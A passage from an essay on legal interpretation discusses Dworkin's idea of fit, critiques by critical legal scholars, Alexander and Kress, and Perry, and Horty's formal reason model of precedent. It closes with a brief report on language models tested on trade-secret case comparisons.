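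But *Lochner* also contains evidence that fit is independent of the interpreter's morals. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes complained in dissent that the majority had ignored established laws that restricted people's freedom to contract, such as bans on Sunday trading and on excessive interest. This is a complaint about fit that a reader of any politics could check. The majority's failure to heed it shows that fit did not bind those judges, but not that Holmes's list of laws depended on his morals. Westmoreland's argument is also mostly confined to constitutional rights. He notes that Dworkin gives certainty more importance in traffic rules, and popular morality more importance in the common law, so the argument has less force against a common-law case like *McLoughlin*.

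### Opposed principles

Critical legal studies was a movement of mostly left-wing American legal scholars that flourished in the late 1970s and 1980s. Its members argued that legal reasoning is not a separate method from moral and political argument. Their case against Dworkin does not require judgments of fit to depend on the interpreter's morals, because they could accept that fit is morally neutral and still argue that it would seldom decide anything.

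Contract law was one of their main examples. Roberto Unger, a leading member of the movement, argued that it contains both a principle that people may agree to whatever terms they like and a counter-principle that courts should not enforce unfair bargains. The two principles conflicted in *Henningsen*, the New Jersey case about the defective car. Andrew Altman's *Legal Realism, Critical Legal Studies, and Dworkin* (1986) describes this view of law as a patchwork quilt. In Altman's account, the crits accept Dworkin's point that law includes principles as well as rules, but deny that one scheme of principles lies behind it, because different statutes and doctrines reflect the victories of political groups with opposed ideals.

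Suppose courts have heard ten disputes over harsh contracts, enforcing six contracts and setting aside four. One lawyer says the law upholds agreements, with an exception for serious unfairness. Another says the law demands fair dealing, with an exception where the parties could look after themselves. Both principles can be made to fit all ten decisions. In the eleventh case, a buyer has signed a long form without reading it. The first lawyer would probably enforce the contract, and the second would probably set it aside. Because both principles fit the past decisions equally well, a judge who follows Dworkin must choose between them on moral grounds.

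Keating (1993), in *Fidelity to Pre-existing Law and the Legitimacy of Legal Decision*, reaches a similar conclusion without joining the crits' wider attack. Against the idea of law as a seamless web of moral principle, he objects that lawyers can weave the same materials into several equally good webs. He asks only that legal reasons decide how the parties' claims rank, not that every case have a demonstrably correct answer, but he thinks existing law alone cannot guarantee even that. Courts must then draw on some other authority and explain why citizens of a democracy should accept it.

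Dworkin replied in *Law's Empire* that the critical legal scholars had mistaken competing principles for contradictory ones. A single scheme can give some weight to both freedom of contract and fair dealing, just as a sensible person values both honesty and kindness. This is a good answer to the charge that the law is incoherent, but a weaker one to the charge that fit does not determine which interpretation a judge should adopt. The judge still has to set the weights, and the ten decisions are consistent with more than one weighting.

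How much this matters depends on how often competing readings fit equally well. In *McLoughlin*, Hercules relied a good deal on his own morality to choose among four principles, but the legal record had already ruled out two of the six candidates. The crits' general claim that opposed readings fit about equally well needs to be supported area by area, and a few striking examples from contract law cannot establish it for all of law.

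### A judge who wants to deny the injunction

Kennedy, one of the crits, also wrote the best-known description of a judge meeting resistance from the law. In *Freedom and Constraint in Adjudication* (1986), he imagined himself as a judge with a case that at first seems to set "the law" against "how-I-want-to-come-out."

Hogan (2015), in *The Misplaced Role of Phenomenology in Duncan Kennedy's Theory of Legal Interpretation*, retells the story of a bus drivers' strike in Boston. Some of the strikers lie down in front of buses operated by non-union drivers, and the company asks for an injunction, a court order to stop them. A rule that forbids protesting workers from interfering with the owner's means of production seems to require the judge to grant the order. He thinks that would be unjust, so he looks for a legal reason to refuse.

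He first tries treating the protest as speech that the First Amendment protects. He feels free, but then panics because he realises he wants to undermine the rule itself as well as win this case for the drivers. He then works through precedents, policy arguments and alternative readings of the rule. Meanwhile he remembers he has sworn to uphold the law. He also knows that other lawyers will criticise him if he justifies his decision badly, and that their criticism would reduce his authority in later cases.

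Kennedy built a theory on this experience. He argued that calling a rule determinate means only that the interpreter worked to reinterpret it the way he wanted and failed. On this view, Hart's clear core is whatever such work fails to change.

The story gives considerable support to those who doubt that fit is independent. The judge starts from the result he wants, and how far he gets depends on his skill and time. A judge who sympathised with the company would have read the rule, found it satisfactory and stopped. So two judges with different politics may honestly disagree about whether the law was clear or open, because only one of them had a reason to test it.

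Defenders of fit can point out that Kennedy's judge felt a conflict before he began his research, because the rule seemed to require an injunction and he did not want one. If his reading of the law simply followed his morals, he would never have felt that conflict. Hogan uses this argument against Kennedy, reasoning that reinterpreting a rule only makes sense if it already seemed to mean something, and that the simplest explanation of why it seemed clear is that in many cases legal rules are clear, as Hart thought. Kennedy could answer that the judge's training produced the first impression, and that an impression which disappears after a week's research was not much of a constraint. But that answer does not help him when the impression survives the research, and his theory assumes that it sometimes does.

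Hogan also doubts that anyone's experience of judging can settle the matter. The feeling of freedom might be self-deception and the feeling of constraint an illusion, and a judge, a law student and a partner in a law firm may experience the same rule differently. Kennedy was imagining himself as a judge, while *A constitutional judge at work* (Ribeiro, 2024) is a first-person account of actual constitutional judging. It describes the same experience of both freedom and constraint. This usefully corroborates Kennedy's account, though Ribeiro wrote the essay as a tribute to Kennedy and modelled it on his method.

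In Hogan's retelling, the rule and the accepted ways of arguing about it come to feel liberating to the judge, while other lawyers and his own integrity constrain him. Fish said something similar about constraint. The expected reaction of other lawyers is independent of the judge's personal morals, since he cannot change it by wishing. It also differs from fit as Dworkin described it, and it would disappear if the profession stopped caring.

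### Waldron's dilemma

When Dworkin distinguishes competing principles from contradictory ones, he assumes that Hercules can turn the patchwork into a coherent whole. Waldron (2006), in *Did Dworkin Ever Answer the Crits?*, argues that this assumption is hard to reconcile with Dworkin's ideal of integrity.

Waldron distinguishes the foreground of a legal system, roughly its statutes and decisions, from the background of principles behind them. Critical legal scholars say that the background is a jumble. Dworkin's best reply is that the background is coherent if a sufficiently resourceful interpreter can make it so. A pragmatist can then ask why a judge should try to make it coherent when she could simply adopt the best principle from now on. Dworkin answers that integrity morally requires her to make coherent sense of the existing law.

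It is hard to decide how strong this duty should be. If judges must keep faith with everything already in the law, including its background principles, and those principles conflict, judges have little freedom to discard some and build a scheme from the rest, which makes the constructive reply to the crits harder to give. But if Dworkin weakens the duty to allow that freedom, he has little left to say to the pragmatist.

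Waldron's later defence of integrity suggests a possible way out, though he does not present it as one. He describes three ways in which political winners could mistreat losers. They could exempt their friends from the law, drop a principle as soon as it helped the other side, or govern as if their opponents had never achieved anything. Integrity forbids all three, and in each case it protects a public act, such as an enactment or a judgment. Waldron compares the moral significance of such acts to that of a promise. Protecting them does not require the principles behind them to have been consistent from the start. A judge could owe strict respect to what legislatures and courts have decided while remaining free to construct the principles that connect their decisions, which answers both the pragmatist and the crits.

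The drawback is that judges with different morals will construct different principles from the same acts. Reformers might win a limit on bakers' hours as a victory for workers, and a later judge might treat it as a narrow health measure that does not bear on other trades. The judge has respected the statute, but the reformers may not recognise this reading as what they won. Waldron himself asks whether the hope of a more respectful community could support anything as demanding as the lawyer's duty to follow precedent. He replies that this kind of respect is a condition of the state's right to use force, and that lawyers have made it into a regular practice that gives people rights.

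### What other lawyers can check

Dworkin's answer to Fish does little to help others check a judge's claims about fit, because it relies on a balance inside one judge's mind. But other lawyers can count the decisions that a reading leaves unexplained, and they can compare the standard of fit that a judge applies in different cases. If a judge rejects one principle because it leaves three decisions unexplained, and the next year accepts a more congenial one that leaves five, lawyers can see this in the published opinions. The judge will then have to explain the difference, and may have a good explanation.

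The wording of a law is another check on the interpreter, but Westmoreland thinks Dworkin weakens even that. The American Constitution forbids the states to take away liberty without "due process of law." Many lawyers, apparently including Dworkin, read this as a limit on the content of laws as well as on procedure. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely called this idea, known as substantive due process, a contradiction in terms, like "green pastel redness."

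Fit excludes some reasons that a free agent could act on. Integrity forbids a court to make the rich share their wealth merely because justice demands it, if no existing law rests on that principle. Kennedy's judge cannot give sympathy for the drivers as his ground and has to find something like free speech instead. But judges can satisfy fit by putting many of their moral reasons in legal form. Westmoreland imagines Max, a judge who believes that every act should maximise overall welfare and who also accepts Dworkin's theory. Max enforces constitutional rights as useful rules of thumb and sets aside free speech whenever he is convinced that enforcing it would do more harm than good. Decisions that protected speakers despite real harm to the public count against his reading, though he can usually claim that they did more good than harm in the long run.

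Fit therefore excludes more reasons under some laws than under others. The statute on wills left Gray little room for his own moral views in *Riggs*. The majority in *Lochner* was interpreting the word "liberty" and had a century of decisions about property to draw on, so it could find legal support for most of what it already believed.

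## Whether fit still matters once a new case arises

Fit measures how well a principle matches cases that courts have already decided, but a judge needs a principle to decide a new case. So even a judge who can measure fit without relying on her own morals must find something in the old cases that bears on the new one. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Ken Kress argued in *Against Legal Principles* (1995) that the old cases contain no such thing. If they are right, a judge who follows Dworkin's method faithfully will decide every new case just as a free ethical judge would.

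### Morality with exceptions

Their argument from fit concludes that legal principles, if judges derive them correctly, will "always collapse into moral principles." Perry (1997), in *Two Models of Legal Principles*, quotes the passage in which they make it, and the steps are roughly these:

1. The law's principles are the ones that best justify past decisions, among those that fit the decisions well enough.
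2. Correct moral principles, with an exception added for each past decision that went against them, fit every past decision.
3. No rival is morally better, because the amended principles differ from correct morality only in cases that are already over.
4. A new case is not one of those cases, so no exception covers it.
5. In every new case, therefore, the best legal principles require whatever correct morality requires.

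Much depends on how narrow the exceptions are. An exception for heirs who killed while drunk would also cover the next heir who kills while drunk. Alexander and Kress have in mind exceptions that exactly match the past mistakes, which in effect means that those particular judgments stand. No judge has direct access to correct morality, so in practice she would have to use her own best view of it.

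Waldron notes that legislatures trying to write the principle behind *Riggs* into statutes have struggled over whether it should cover every degree of homicide, including that of a woman who kills in response to domestic violence. Suppose a state has no such statute and its courts have decided ten disputes over heirs who unlawfully killed the person they stood to inherit from. Five of the heirs meant to kill, and all five lost the inheritance. Of the five who did not mean to kill, four lost it and one kept it.

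In the eleventh case, a woman shoved her violent husband during a fight, harder than self-defence allows, and he died of the fall. A jury convicted her of manslaughter, and his will leaves her the house. The judge believes that only people who meant to kill should lose an inheritance, and let us suppose that she is right. She has three principles to consider:

- *Intent*: people who meant to kill cannot inherit from their victims, but other killers can. This is correct morality, and it matches six of the ten decisions.
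- *Intent with exceptions*: the same, except that the four contrary results stand. This matches all ten.
- *Any unlawful killing*: nobody can inherit from a person they unlawfully killed. This is less just, but it is a single principle and matches nine.

The judge gives *intent* ten out of ten for moral merit and gives *any unlawful killing* six out of ten. Alexander and Kress think *intent with exceptions* also gets ten, because it treats every future litigant correctly.

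| Principle | Decisions matched | Moral merit | Meets a pass mark of eight | Fit plus merit | The widow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intent* | 6 | 10 | No | 16 | Inherits |
| *Intent with exceptions* | 10 | 10 | Yes | 20 | Inherits |
| *Any unlawful killing* | 9 | 6 | Yes | 15 | Loses |

If fit is a pass mark, *intent* is eliminated and *intent with exceptions* beats *any unlawful killing* on merit. If fit is a continuing weight, *intent with exceptions* wins again, whatever the weight, because no rival does better on fit or merit. The widow inherits either way, as she would if the judge had consulted no past decisions. She would also inherit if all ten decisions had gone the other way, because the judge would just need six exceptions instead of four.

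### Whether a list of exceptions can be a principle

Dworkin would naturally reply that a list of exceptions is not a principle. The widow resembles the four heirs who killed unintentionally and lost their cases. A judge who endorses those results but lets her inherit needs a relevant difference between her and them, and the list shows only that their cases came earlier. Dworkin's ideal of integrity forbids this kind of distinction.

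Alexander and Kress answer that all these people were treated equally in one sense, because the court applied to each its best view of justice at the time. They could also replace the list with a general rule that final judgments stand. Such a rule singles nobody out, and courts already follow something like it, since a court that overrules a precedent does not usually reopen the old case and return the money.

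But a rule of finality explains only why nobody reopens the four cases, not why the heirs should have lost them, and Dworkin is looking for principles that justify past decisions. If a principle fits only the decisions it would justify, *intent with exceptions* fits the same six decisions as *intent*, and both fall short of the pass mark. That leaves *any unlawful killing* as the only candidate, so the widow loses, and the judge has departed from her own moral view because of what earlier courts did.

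She does not always have to depart from it, even without the exceptions. If fit is a continuing weight and counts as much as merit, *intent* beats *any unlawful killing* by sixteen to fifteen despite its poorer fit. But if a point of merit is worth only half a point of fit, *any unlawful killing* wins by twelve to eleven.

The height of the pass mark matters too, since a mark of six would let *intent* qualify again and win on merit. In a later article, *Coherentist Methodology is Morally Better Than Either its Proponents Or its Critics Think*, Kress (1999) knows of no persuasive argument for setting the mark high. He thinks lawyers have borrowed the idea from theories on which beliefs are true or justified because they cohere. Those theories need a high degree of fit with some set of beliefs, because otherwise a consistent fairy tale could pass as knowledge. A judge trying to do justice under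 the law is in a different position and needs a separate reason to stay close to the record.

Kress himself describes one possible reason. As a first crude approximation, he says, a lower mark would lead judges with good moral judgment to do justice more often, but those with poor judgment to do more injustice. Whoever sets the mark cannot know which sort of judge will apply it. That seems a fair argument for caution, though not for any particular number.

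Kress also discusses the political philosopher John Rawls's view that judges should draw only on values within a conception of justice that citizens can share. They could appeal to a social minimum that covers basic needs, but not to Rawls's own difference principle (which allows inequalities only where they benefit the worst off) unless a statute contained it as a guideline. On this view, a judge may not put forward a moral principle merely because it is correct. She could still add exceptions to the shared values, so the argument from fit would still apply in an altered form. It would equate the law in new cases with those shared values rather than with the whole of the judge's morality.

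If the judge applies *any unlawful killing*, she takes a house from a woman she thinks should have it, on a principle she believes is mistaken. Once her ruling is added to the record, *any unlawful killing* fits ten of eleven decisions and *intent* still fits only six, so the next judge who shares her views will find it harder to act on them.

Alexander and Kress think principles like this combine the faults of rules and of morality. An enacted rule has a fixed wording and can give clear guidance. Correct moral principles may be hard to apply, but at least they are correct. A principle that a court constructs to justify past mistakes is neither clear nor correct. Alexander and Kress would have judges use rules for guidance and morality for correctness, and abandon legal principles.

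### Starting from the earlier court's reasons

Perry thinks Alexander and Kress attack only one account of legal principles, which he calls the rationalization model. On this model, past decisions lay down rules that bind later judges, and a judge with a new case looks for the principles that best justify those rules. If some of the rules are wrong, the principles will probably be second-best.

Perry's alternative, the primacy model, starts from the reasons earlier courts gave. A legal principle begins as a moral principle that some court thought correct and used to decide a case. Later judges presume it is correct, and may change or reject it only when their confidence that it is mistaken passes a certain level, which Perry calls an epistemic threshold. The principle is legal because its standing depends partly on what a court did.

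He uses two invented cases to compare the models. Judge Jasper has to decide whether to order a pregnant woman into treatment for a drug addiction that poses a serious risk of brain damage to her child. No statute or precedent covers the question. Jasper firmly believes that a fetus is not a person, but he orders treatment because he thinks the community has an interest in protecting potential human life from serious injury. Judge Julia, who doubts Jasper's reasoning, then hears the case of a woman whose drug carries only a remote risk that her child will lose some hearing later in life.

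On the rationalization model, Julia must accept Jasper's rule but may choose her own justification for it. She rejects the community's interest and instead adopts the principle that a fetus is a person, which she finds doubtful but somewhat more plausible. She then decides that the mother's autonomy outweighs such a small risk and refuses to order treatment. On the primacy model, she must ask whether Jasper was clearly wrong. She is not sure enough that he was, so she reasons as if the community had the interest he described, and finds that the mother's autonomy outweighs that interest too in this case. The mother goes free on either model, but only the rationalization model leaves a precedent that a fetus is a person. That precedent could change the outcome of a later case about a more serious risk or about abortion.

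Perry expects the threshold to be higher for old precedents that have survived several challenges, for large changes in the law, and in areas such as contract, where people need to know in advance where they stand. He expects it to be lower where the existing rule seems to cause great injustice. He finds the same reasoning in *O'Brien v Robinson*, a 1973 British case in which Lord Diplock declined to depart from earlier rulings. Diplock thought the law might easily have developed differently, but he was not persuaded that its actual development was "clearly wrong."

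The primacy model offers a more direct answer to the argument from fit than integrity does. The argument assumes that a judge may choose among all the principles anyone can devise. On the primacy model, the judge's candidate principles come from the reasoning of earlier courts, and no court has ever ruled against an heir on the ground that morality applies in every case except his. The judge in the widow's case must start from the reasons the four courts gave, presumably that nobody should profit from an unlawful killing. If she merely thinks those courts were mistaken, the widow loses. The widow can inherit if the judge is confident that they were clearly wrong and has the power to overrule them.

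On Perry's reading, Dworkin falls somewhere between the two models. In 1967 he treated precedent as one set of principles competing with others, which is close to the primacy model, and he later moved towards rationalization. But he could still have judges count as settled law only rules that have some morally plausible justification. In the widow's case, the four decisions would then drop out if they were indefensible, leaving six, of which *intent* fits all and *any unlawful killing* fits five. The four are probably defensible, though, since a sensible person could think that anyone who unlawfully kills should not inherit from the victim, so the judge would have to keep counting them.

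Alexander and Kress replied to Perry and another critic, Michael Moore, in *Replies to Our Critics* (1997), and Alexander, at least, kept his position. In *Legal Objectivity and the Illusion of Legal Principles* (2008), he holds that the function of law is to settle moral controversies. He thinks determinate rules can do this and are morally desirable, even though they will sometimes conflict with morality. He still denies that any norm can play the role Dworkin gives to legal principles. This view preserves a sharp contrast between law and free ethical judgment wherever a clear rule applies, so it fits Gray's dissent in *Riggs* well but not Earl's maxim.

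### Principles that rest on social facts

The argument from fit depends on judges selecting principles partly for their moral merit, because that is how correct morality gets into the law. A positivist can do without this selection. In *For Legal Principles*, Berman (2017) accepts that Alexander and Kress may have shown that legal principles cannot provide the moral justification for legal rules that Dworkin wanted from them. But he argues that Alexander and Kress have cast no doubt on another kind of principle, basic legal norms that have weight, rest directly on social facts and determine what the legal rules are.

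On such an account, the maxim about profiting from wrongdoing could be law in New York because of what people there do and accept, whether or not it is morally sound. *Intent with exceptions* would not be law, however good it was, unless such social facts supported it. A judge who followed her conscience could get the law wrong, so her legal and moral conclusions could differ in new cases.

The difficulty is explaining what determines how much each principle weighs. Perry, writing twenty years earlier, endorsed Dworkin's point that custom hardly seems subtle enough to do this. Lawyers may all accept that wrongdoers should not profit and that courts should respect wills, yet have no shared practice for weighing these principles against each other when a battered wife has killed her husband. If social facts don't settle the weights, the judge has to supply them herself. Berman's account also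 leaves open why she should follow a principle she thinks mistaken, since the existence of a legal norm does not by itself give her a moral reason to apply it.

### The value of agreeing with past mistakes

Alexander and Kress think she has no such reason. The reason usually given is equality, or treating like cases alike, but they point out that people need a moral theory to say which cases are alike. If the correct theory makes intent decisive, equality as that theory understands it cannot require the judge to take the widow's house. The four heirs who lost may have a complaint about their own cases, but taking the widow's house gives nothing back to them.

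Perry replies that this would be convincing if judges knew which theory was correct. They usually face several plausible theories, which differ over which cases are alike. A judge who keeps to the earlier courts' principle has a reasonable chance of being right and treating everyone correctly, whereas abandoning it guarantees that past and present litigants are treated inconsistently. She should therefore abandon it only when she is confident enough of her own view.

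This is the best answer in the debate, but uncertainty alone gives it little support. Suppose the judge is 60 percent sure that only intent should count. If she follows the old principle, there is a 60 percent chance that she wrongs the widow. If she follows her own view, there is a 40 percent chance that she wrongs whoever would otherwise get the house. Her choice does not affect the four earlier heirs. If she only wants to avoid wronging the people in this case, she should follow her own view whenever she is more than half sure of it.

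A higher threshold is justified only if inconsistency is bad in itself. If it is half as bad as wronging a litigant, the judge should depart from the old principle only when she is more than 75 percent sure that it is wrong. But Alexander and Kress deny that inconsistency is bad in itself, so Perry needs a further reason to think it is. Waldron's idea that respect for past decisions reconciles people who disagree about justice could provide one. That idea seems most persuasive when the earlier decisions were reasonable and the judge might well be mistaken, and much less persuasive when she knows they were wrong.

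The earlier decisions are also evidence. If four courts considered the question carefully and disagreed with the judge, she should perhaps be less than 60 percent sure. A free ethical agent would take that evidence into account too, so this does not distinguish the two kinds of judgment.

Reliance raises a similar problem. Alexander and Kress accept that past mistakes can matter because people come to expect similar decisions and plan accordingly. Perry objects that an expectation counts only if it is justified. Someone's expectation that Judge Julia will always rule in his favour gives her no reason to do so. People can reasonably rely on past decisions only because courts encourage them to, and courts need a prior reason to encourage it. Perry is right that reliance cannot explain why the practice should begin. Yet once it exists, a free agent who had never heard of integrity would also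 have to consider the people who depend on it. In the widow's case there may be few such people, since hardly anyone makes plans that depend on a killer's right to inherit.

Alexander and Kress also object that a mistaken principle has no real weight, so any weight a judge gives it is arbitrary. Perry answers that each plausible moral theory gives its principles rough weights, and that even the correct theory would not supply exact ones. Waldron doubts that moral principles are easier to weigh than legal ones, because intuition "just gives us whatever answer we want or need." If Waldron is right, weighing mistaken legal principles is no more arbitrary than weighing moral ones.

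Perry adds that a judge may not revise a higher court's reasoning so drastically that she in effect overrules its decision, even if she is certain that the higher court was wrong. Doubt about her own moral views cannot be the reason for this duty, because the duty also binds a judge who has no doubt.

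## How precedent binds, in a formal model

A judge may have to follow a higher court's decision even when she is certain it was wrong, so she needs to know which later cases it controls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* calls this binding force practical authority, because the decision helps make the law even where the court got it wrong. A decision that is only good evidence of the right answer has theoretical authority.

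### A rule, a result or a ranking of reasons

Suppose a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives it to a woman who pays nothing and doesn't know the transfer is wrongful. A court orders her to return it because she received it in breach of trust and did not pay. In a later case the facts are the same, except that the recipient has already used the property as security for a loan. Theorists disagree about whether the earlier decision binds the court in this case.

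Larry Alexander, who attacks legal principles because he prefers determinate rules, has argued with Emily Sherwin that a precedent lays down a rule. Here the rule is that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust without paying for it must return it. Unless a later court has the power to overrule the earlier decision and does so, it must apply this rule much as it would a statute, and the borrower loses.

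Courts often distinguish a precedent even when its rule covers the new facts. Some who hold that precedents are rules, including Raz, reply that later courts may narrow a rule if they keep all its original requirements and only add to them, and if the narrower rule still produces the original result in the original case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this power is hard to explain if precedents are rules, because even a low court may distinguish a decision of the highest court, though it could never overrule it.

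On the result account, a precedent controls a new case only if the new facts favor the side that won at least as strongly as the old ones did. The earlier court's stated reasons are not binding. The loan makes the later case weaker for the person who wants the property back, so the later court may decide either way.

Grant Lamond proposed that a precedent records a judgment about which considerations outweighed which others, and that later courts must treat this judgment as correct. The later court must accept that breach of trust and lack of payment outweigh the recipient's innocence. But no court has yet weighed them against the loan, so the later court may still find for the borrower. The American philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a precise theory, the reason model. His *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as gradually producing "a social priority ordering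 on reasons" instead of making and modifying rules.

### Horty's definitions

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out the model in these terms:

- *Factor*: a legally relevant fact that favours one side.
- *Reason*: a set of factors that all favour the same side. Adding a factor never weakens a reason, so a reason is at least as strong as any smaller reason it contains.
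- *Case*: a set of facts *X*, a reason *R* and an outcome *s*. *X* contains every factor present, on both sides. *R* contains the winner's factors that the court relied on, and so supplies the court's rule, "if *R*, then *s*."
- *Ranking*: a decision ranks reason *V* above reason *U*, written *U* < *V*, when *V* favours the winner and contains all of *R*, and *U* consists of factors that favoured the loser in that case.
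- *Consistency*: a set of cases is consistent unless it yields both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U* for some pair of reasons.

If the past cases are consistent, a court may decide a new case for a stated reason only if adding that decision and its reason keeps the set consistent. The court must find for one side if no reason available on the facts would allow it to find for the other.

### A tenant and a landlord

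Suppose courts in some city decide whether landlords may evict tenants, and only four factors matter. Two favour the tenant: the landlord left the heating broken (*t1*), and the tenant has a young child (*t2*). Two favour the landlord: the tenant paid the rent late (*l1*), and the tenant sublet a room without permission (*l2*). Each side can have its first factor, its second or both, so there are nine possible situations in which both sides have at least one factor.

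In the earliest case, the heating was broken and the rent was late. The court finds for the tenant because of the heating. The landlord's only reason was {*l1*}, and the tenant's reasons that contain *t1* are {*t1*} and {*t1*, *t2*}. The heating ruling therefore creates two rankings:

- {*l1*} < {*t1*}
- {*l1*} < {*t1*, *t2*}

Now suppose a tenant with broken heating and a young child pays late. A judge who wanted to evict her could cite only the late rent. But because her heating is broken, evicting her would imply {*t1*} < {*l1*} and contradict the heating ruling. The tenant must therefore win, and a tenant must also win if the original facts recur exactly.

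The heating ruling leaves the other seven situations open. In three of them the heating works, so the court's reason does not apply. In the other four the tenant has sublet, a point for the landlord that the earlier court never considered. If a tenant has broken heating, pays late and has also sublet, a later judge may distinguish the heating ruling and evict because of the subletting, but not because of the late rent alone. Evicting because of the subletting ranks {*t1*} below {*l2*}, which is compatible with ranking {*t1*} above {*l1*}.

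Before any such case arises, a different court hears the case of a tenant who has a young child and has sublet. It finds for the landlord because of the subletting, which creates the rankings {*t2*} < {*l2*} and {*t2*} < {*l1*, *l2*}. Neither ranking conflicts with the heating ruling. The subletting ruling settles two more situations and leaves five open.

| Factors present | After the heating ruling | After the subletting ruling |
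|---|---|---|
| *t1*, *l1* | Tenant wins | Tenant wins |
| *t1*, *t2*, *l1* | Tenant wins | Tenant wins |
| *t2*, *l2* | Open | Landlord wins |
| *t2*, *l1*, *l2* | Open | Landlord wins |
| *t1*, *l2* | Open | Open |
| *t1*, *l1*, *l2* | Open | Open |
| *t2*, *l1* | Open | Open |
| *t1*, *t2*, *l2* | Open | Open |
| *t1*, *t2*, *l1*, *l2* | Open | Open |

If the heating ruling had laid down a strict rule that no landlord may evict a tenant whose heating is broken, it would have settled six situations. The result account settles the same two situations as the reason model. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains that the result account is the special case in which the court's reason includes every factor on the winner's side. The two accounts agree here because the heating was the only factor in the tenant's favour. If she had also had a child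 and the court had still relied only on the heating, the reason model would again settle two situations, but the result account would settle only one, because a later tenant without a child would have a weaker case.

### What the judge must accept and what she may choose

Suppose a judge thinks it cruel to evict a young child, whatever the parents have done. If the heating works and the tenant has sublet, she must still order the family's eviction, whether or not the rent was late. The model therefore passes the test of readiness to act against one's own moral view, at least in settled situations. It also avoids the argument of Alexander and Kress that fit leaves every new case to morality. A new tenant with a child, broken heating and late rent was not a party to any past case, but the heating ruling still controls her case. The judge cannot avoid that ruling by making an exception for the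 earlier tenant, because being the earlier tenant is not a factor.

Precedent also restricts the judge in open situations, though less. Suppose the heating is broken and the tenant has both a child and a subtenant. The judge may find for the tenant, but she has to rely on the heating, with or without the child, because the subletting ruling has already ranked the child below the subletting as a reason. Her opinion would cite the heating even if the child was what persuaded her, so a free ethical judge and a constrained one could reach the same result and publish different reasons.

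Beyond this, the model does not determine how to choose, and the choice can have large effects. For example, in the open situation with broken heating, late rent and subletting, the judge could find for the landlord because of the subletting, which would leave three situations open. She could instead find for the tenant because of the heating, which would settle every situation with broken heating and leave only one open, in which a tenant with a child pays late. Both decisions are permissible, so she has to choose on some other ground, which may be her own morality.

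How often judges have this freedom depends on the number of factors. Suppose each side has *n* possible factors, the court's reason contains *r* of the winner's, and *k* factors favoured the loser. One ruling then settles 2^(*n* − *r*) × (2^*k* − 1) situations. A precedent therefore settles more situations when its stated reason contains fewer factors and when more factors favoured the loser. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) reproduces the 26 factors that CATO, a long-standing computer model of legal argument, uses for trade secret disputes. Thirteen favour each side, which makes about 67 million combinations with factors on both sides. A ruling on a case with two factors on each side, resting on one of the winner's, settles 12,288 of them, or roughly one in 5,500.

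The judge has less freedom than that figure suggests. Some combinations are impossible, since a company cannot both have security measures and have none, and most real disputes probably follow a few familiar patterns. But a few precedents will still leave most imaginable cases open.

The rankings also come from many judges. The court that protected the tenant with broken heating may have sympathised with tenants generally, and the court that punished subletting may have sympathised with landlords. A later judge must respect both rankings, even if she would have chosen neither. So in settled cases she applies a combination of moral views that perhaps no single person holds.

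### Narrowed and conflicting precedents

The reason model assumes that everyone knows what the earlier court's reason was. Mullins examines what happens when later courts revise that reason. In one of his examples, a court holds that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry her dog. The court's reason is that the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court did not rely on that. A later passenger has an assistance dog that is not on a leash. If the airline has no new argument, the model requires the passenger to win.

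A judge who dislikes this result might say that the earlier decision also depended on the leash. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The House of Lords did this with the old doctrine that employers were not liable when one employee injured another. It limited the earlier cases to employees engaged in the same activity.

Mullins proves that if courts may reinterpret earlier courts' reasons without limit, the reason model collapses into the result account. A judge could always rewrite the earlier court's reason to include every factor that favoured the winner, so the court's actual words would bind nobody. A judge would still have to follow the precedent in any case at least as strong for the earlier winner's side. In the tenancy example, a judge could not rewrite the heating ruling to evict a tenant who also has a child.

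One way to save the reason model is to count the missing leash as a new factor in the airline's favour, so that the judge is merely distinguishing. This seems natural in the dog case but does not work everywhere. Bribing a rival's employee to reveal secrets counts against a company, but not having done so hardly counts in its favour. Horty regards such narrowing as overruling by implication. Mullins treats it as a limited form of overruling and suggests further limits. Treating it as overruling seems better, since a court that drops part of an earlier court's reasoning should have to defend doing so.

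The definitions also assume that past decisions are consistent, but real ones may not be. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example from trade secrets in which a defendant wins despite having a weaker case than an earlier defendant who lost. Both decisions can then apply to a later case and require opposite results.

The ten inheritance disputes in the argument from fit have the same problem. Four heirs who killed unintentionally lost their inheritance, and a fifth kept it. Unless something else set the fifth heir apart, the four decisions rank the unlawful killing above the lack of intent, and the fifth reverses that ranking. Dworkin's Hercules would probably treat the decisions on one side as mistakes.

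Formal theorists have looked for more mechanical solutions. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) takes account of which courts bind which others, and lets judges discard a decision made in ignorance of a binding precedent. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion of a more general reason model that does not need a consistent record. These methods help with isolated errors, but if the critical legal scholars are right that opposed principles run through the law, many conflicts will not come from a court's ignorance of precedent.

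Suppose the judge in the widow's case can set the fifth decision aside. She still may not use the lack of intent to kill as her reason for letting the widow inherit, because four courts have ranked that reason too low. But the widow's husband was violent towards her. If none of the four heirs had killed an abuser, his violence is a new factor, and the judge may use it to distinguish the earlier cases. The widow then keeps the house, as the judge wanted, but the ruling rests on the husband's violence, while the judge thinks only intent should matter.

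### Tests with language models

Once someone has listed the factors, comparing cases mostly means applying definitions. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) could therefore use a simple program to compute the correct answers when they tested six language models in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*. Each of the three tasks had 253 problems. Each problem paired a new trade-secret dispute with a precedent, both artificial and both described by four factors.

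All six models perfectly completed the easiest task, listing the differences that might justify departing from the precedent. These differences included factors that had helped the earlier winner but were missing from the new case, which Horty would not accept as grounds for distinguishing. The models then received a chart linking factors to broader legal concerns and had to say whether a lawyer could stress a given difference, and whether the opponent could play it down by pointing to another fact that served the same concern. The five models that reasoned step by step before answering were right 65 to 92 percent of the time.

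The hardest task was to find every difference that a lawyer could stress and an opponent could not play down. The same five models scored only 11 to 34 percent on it, but an answer had to match the full list exactly to count as correct. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are probably out of date.

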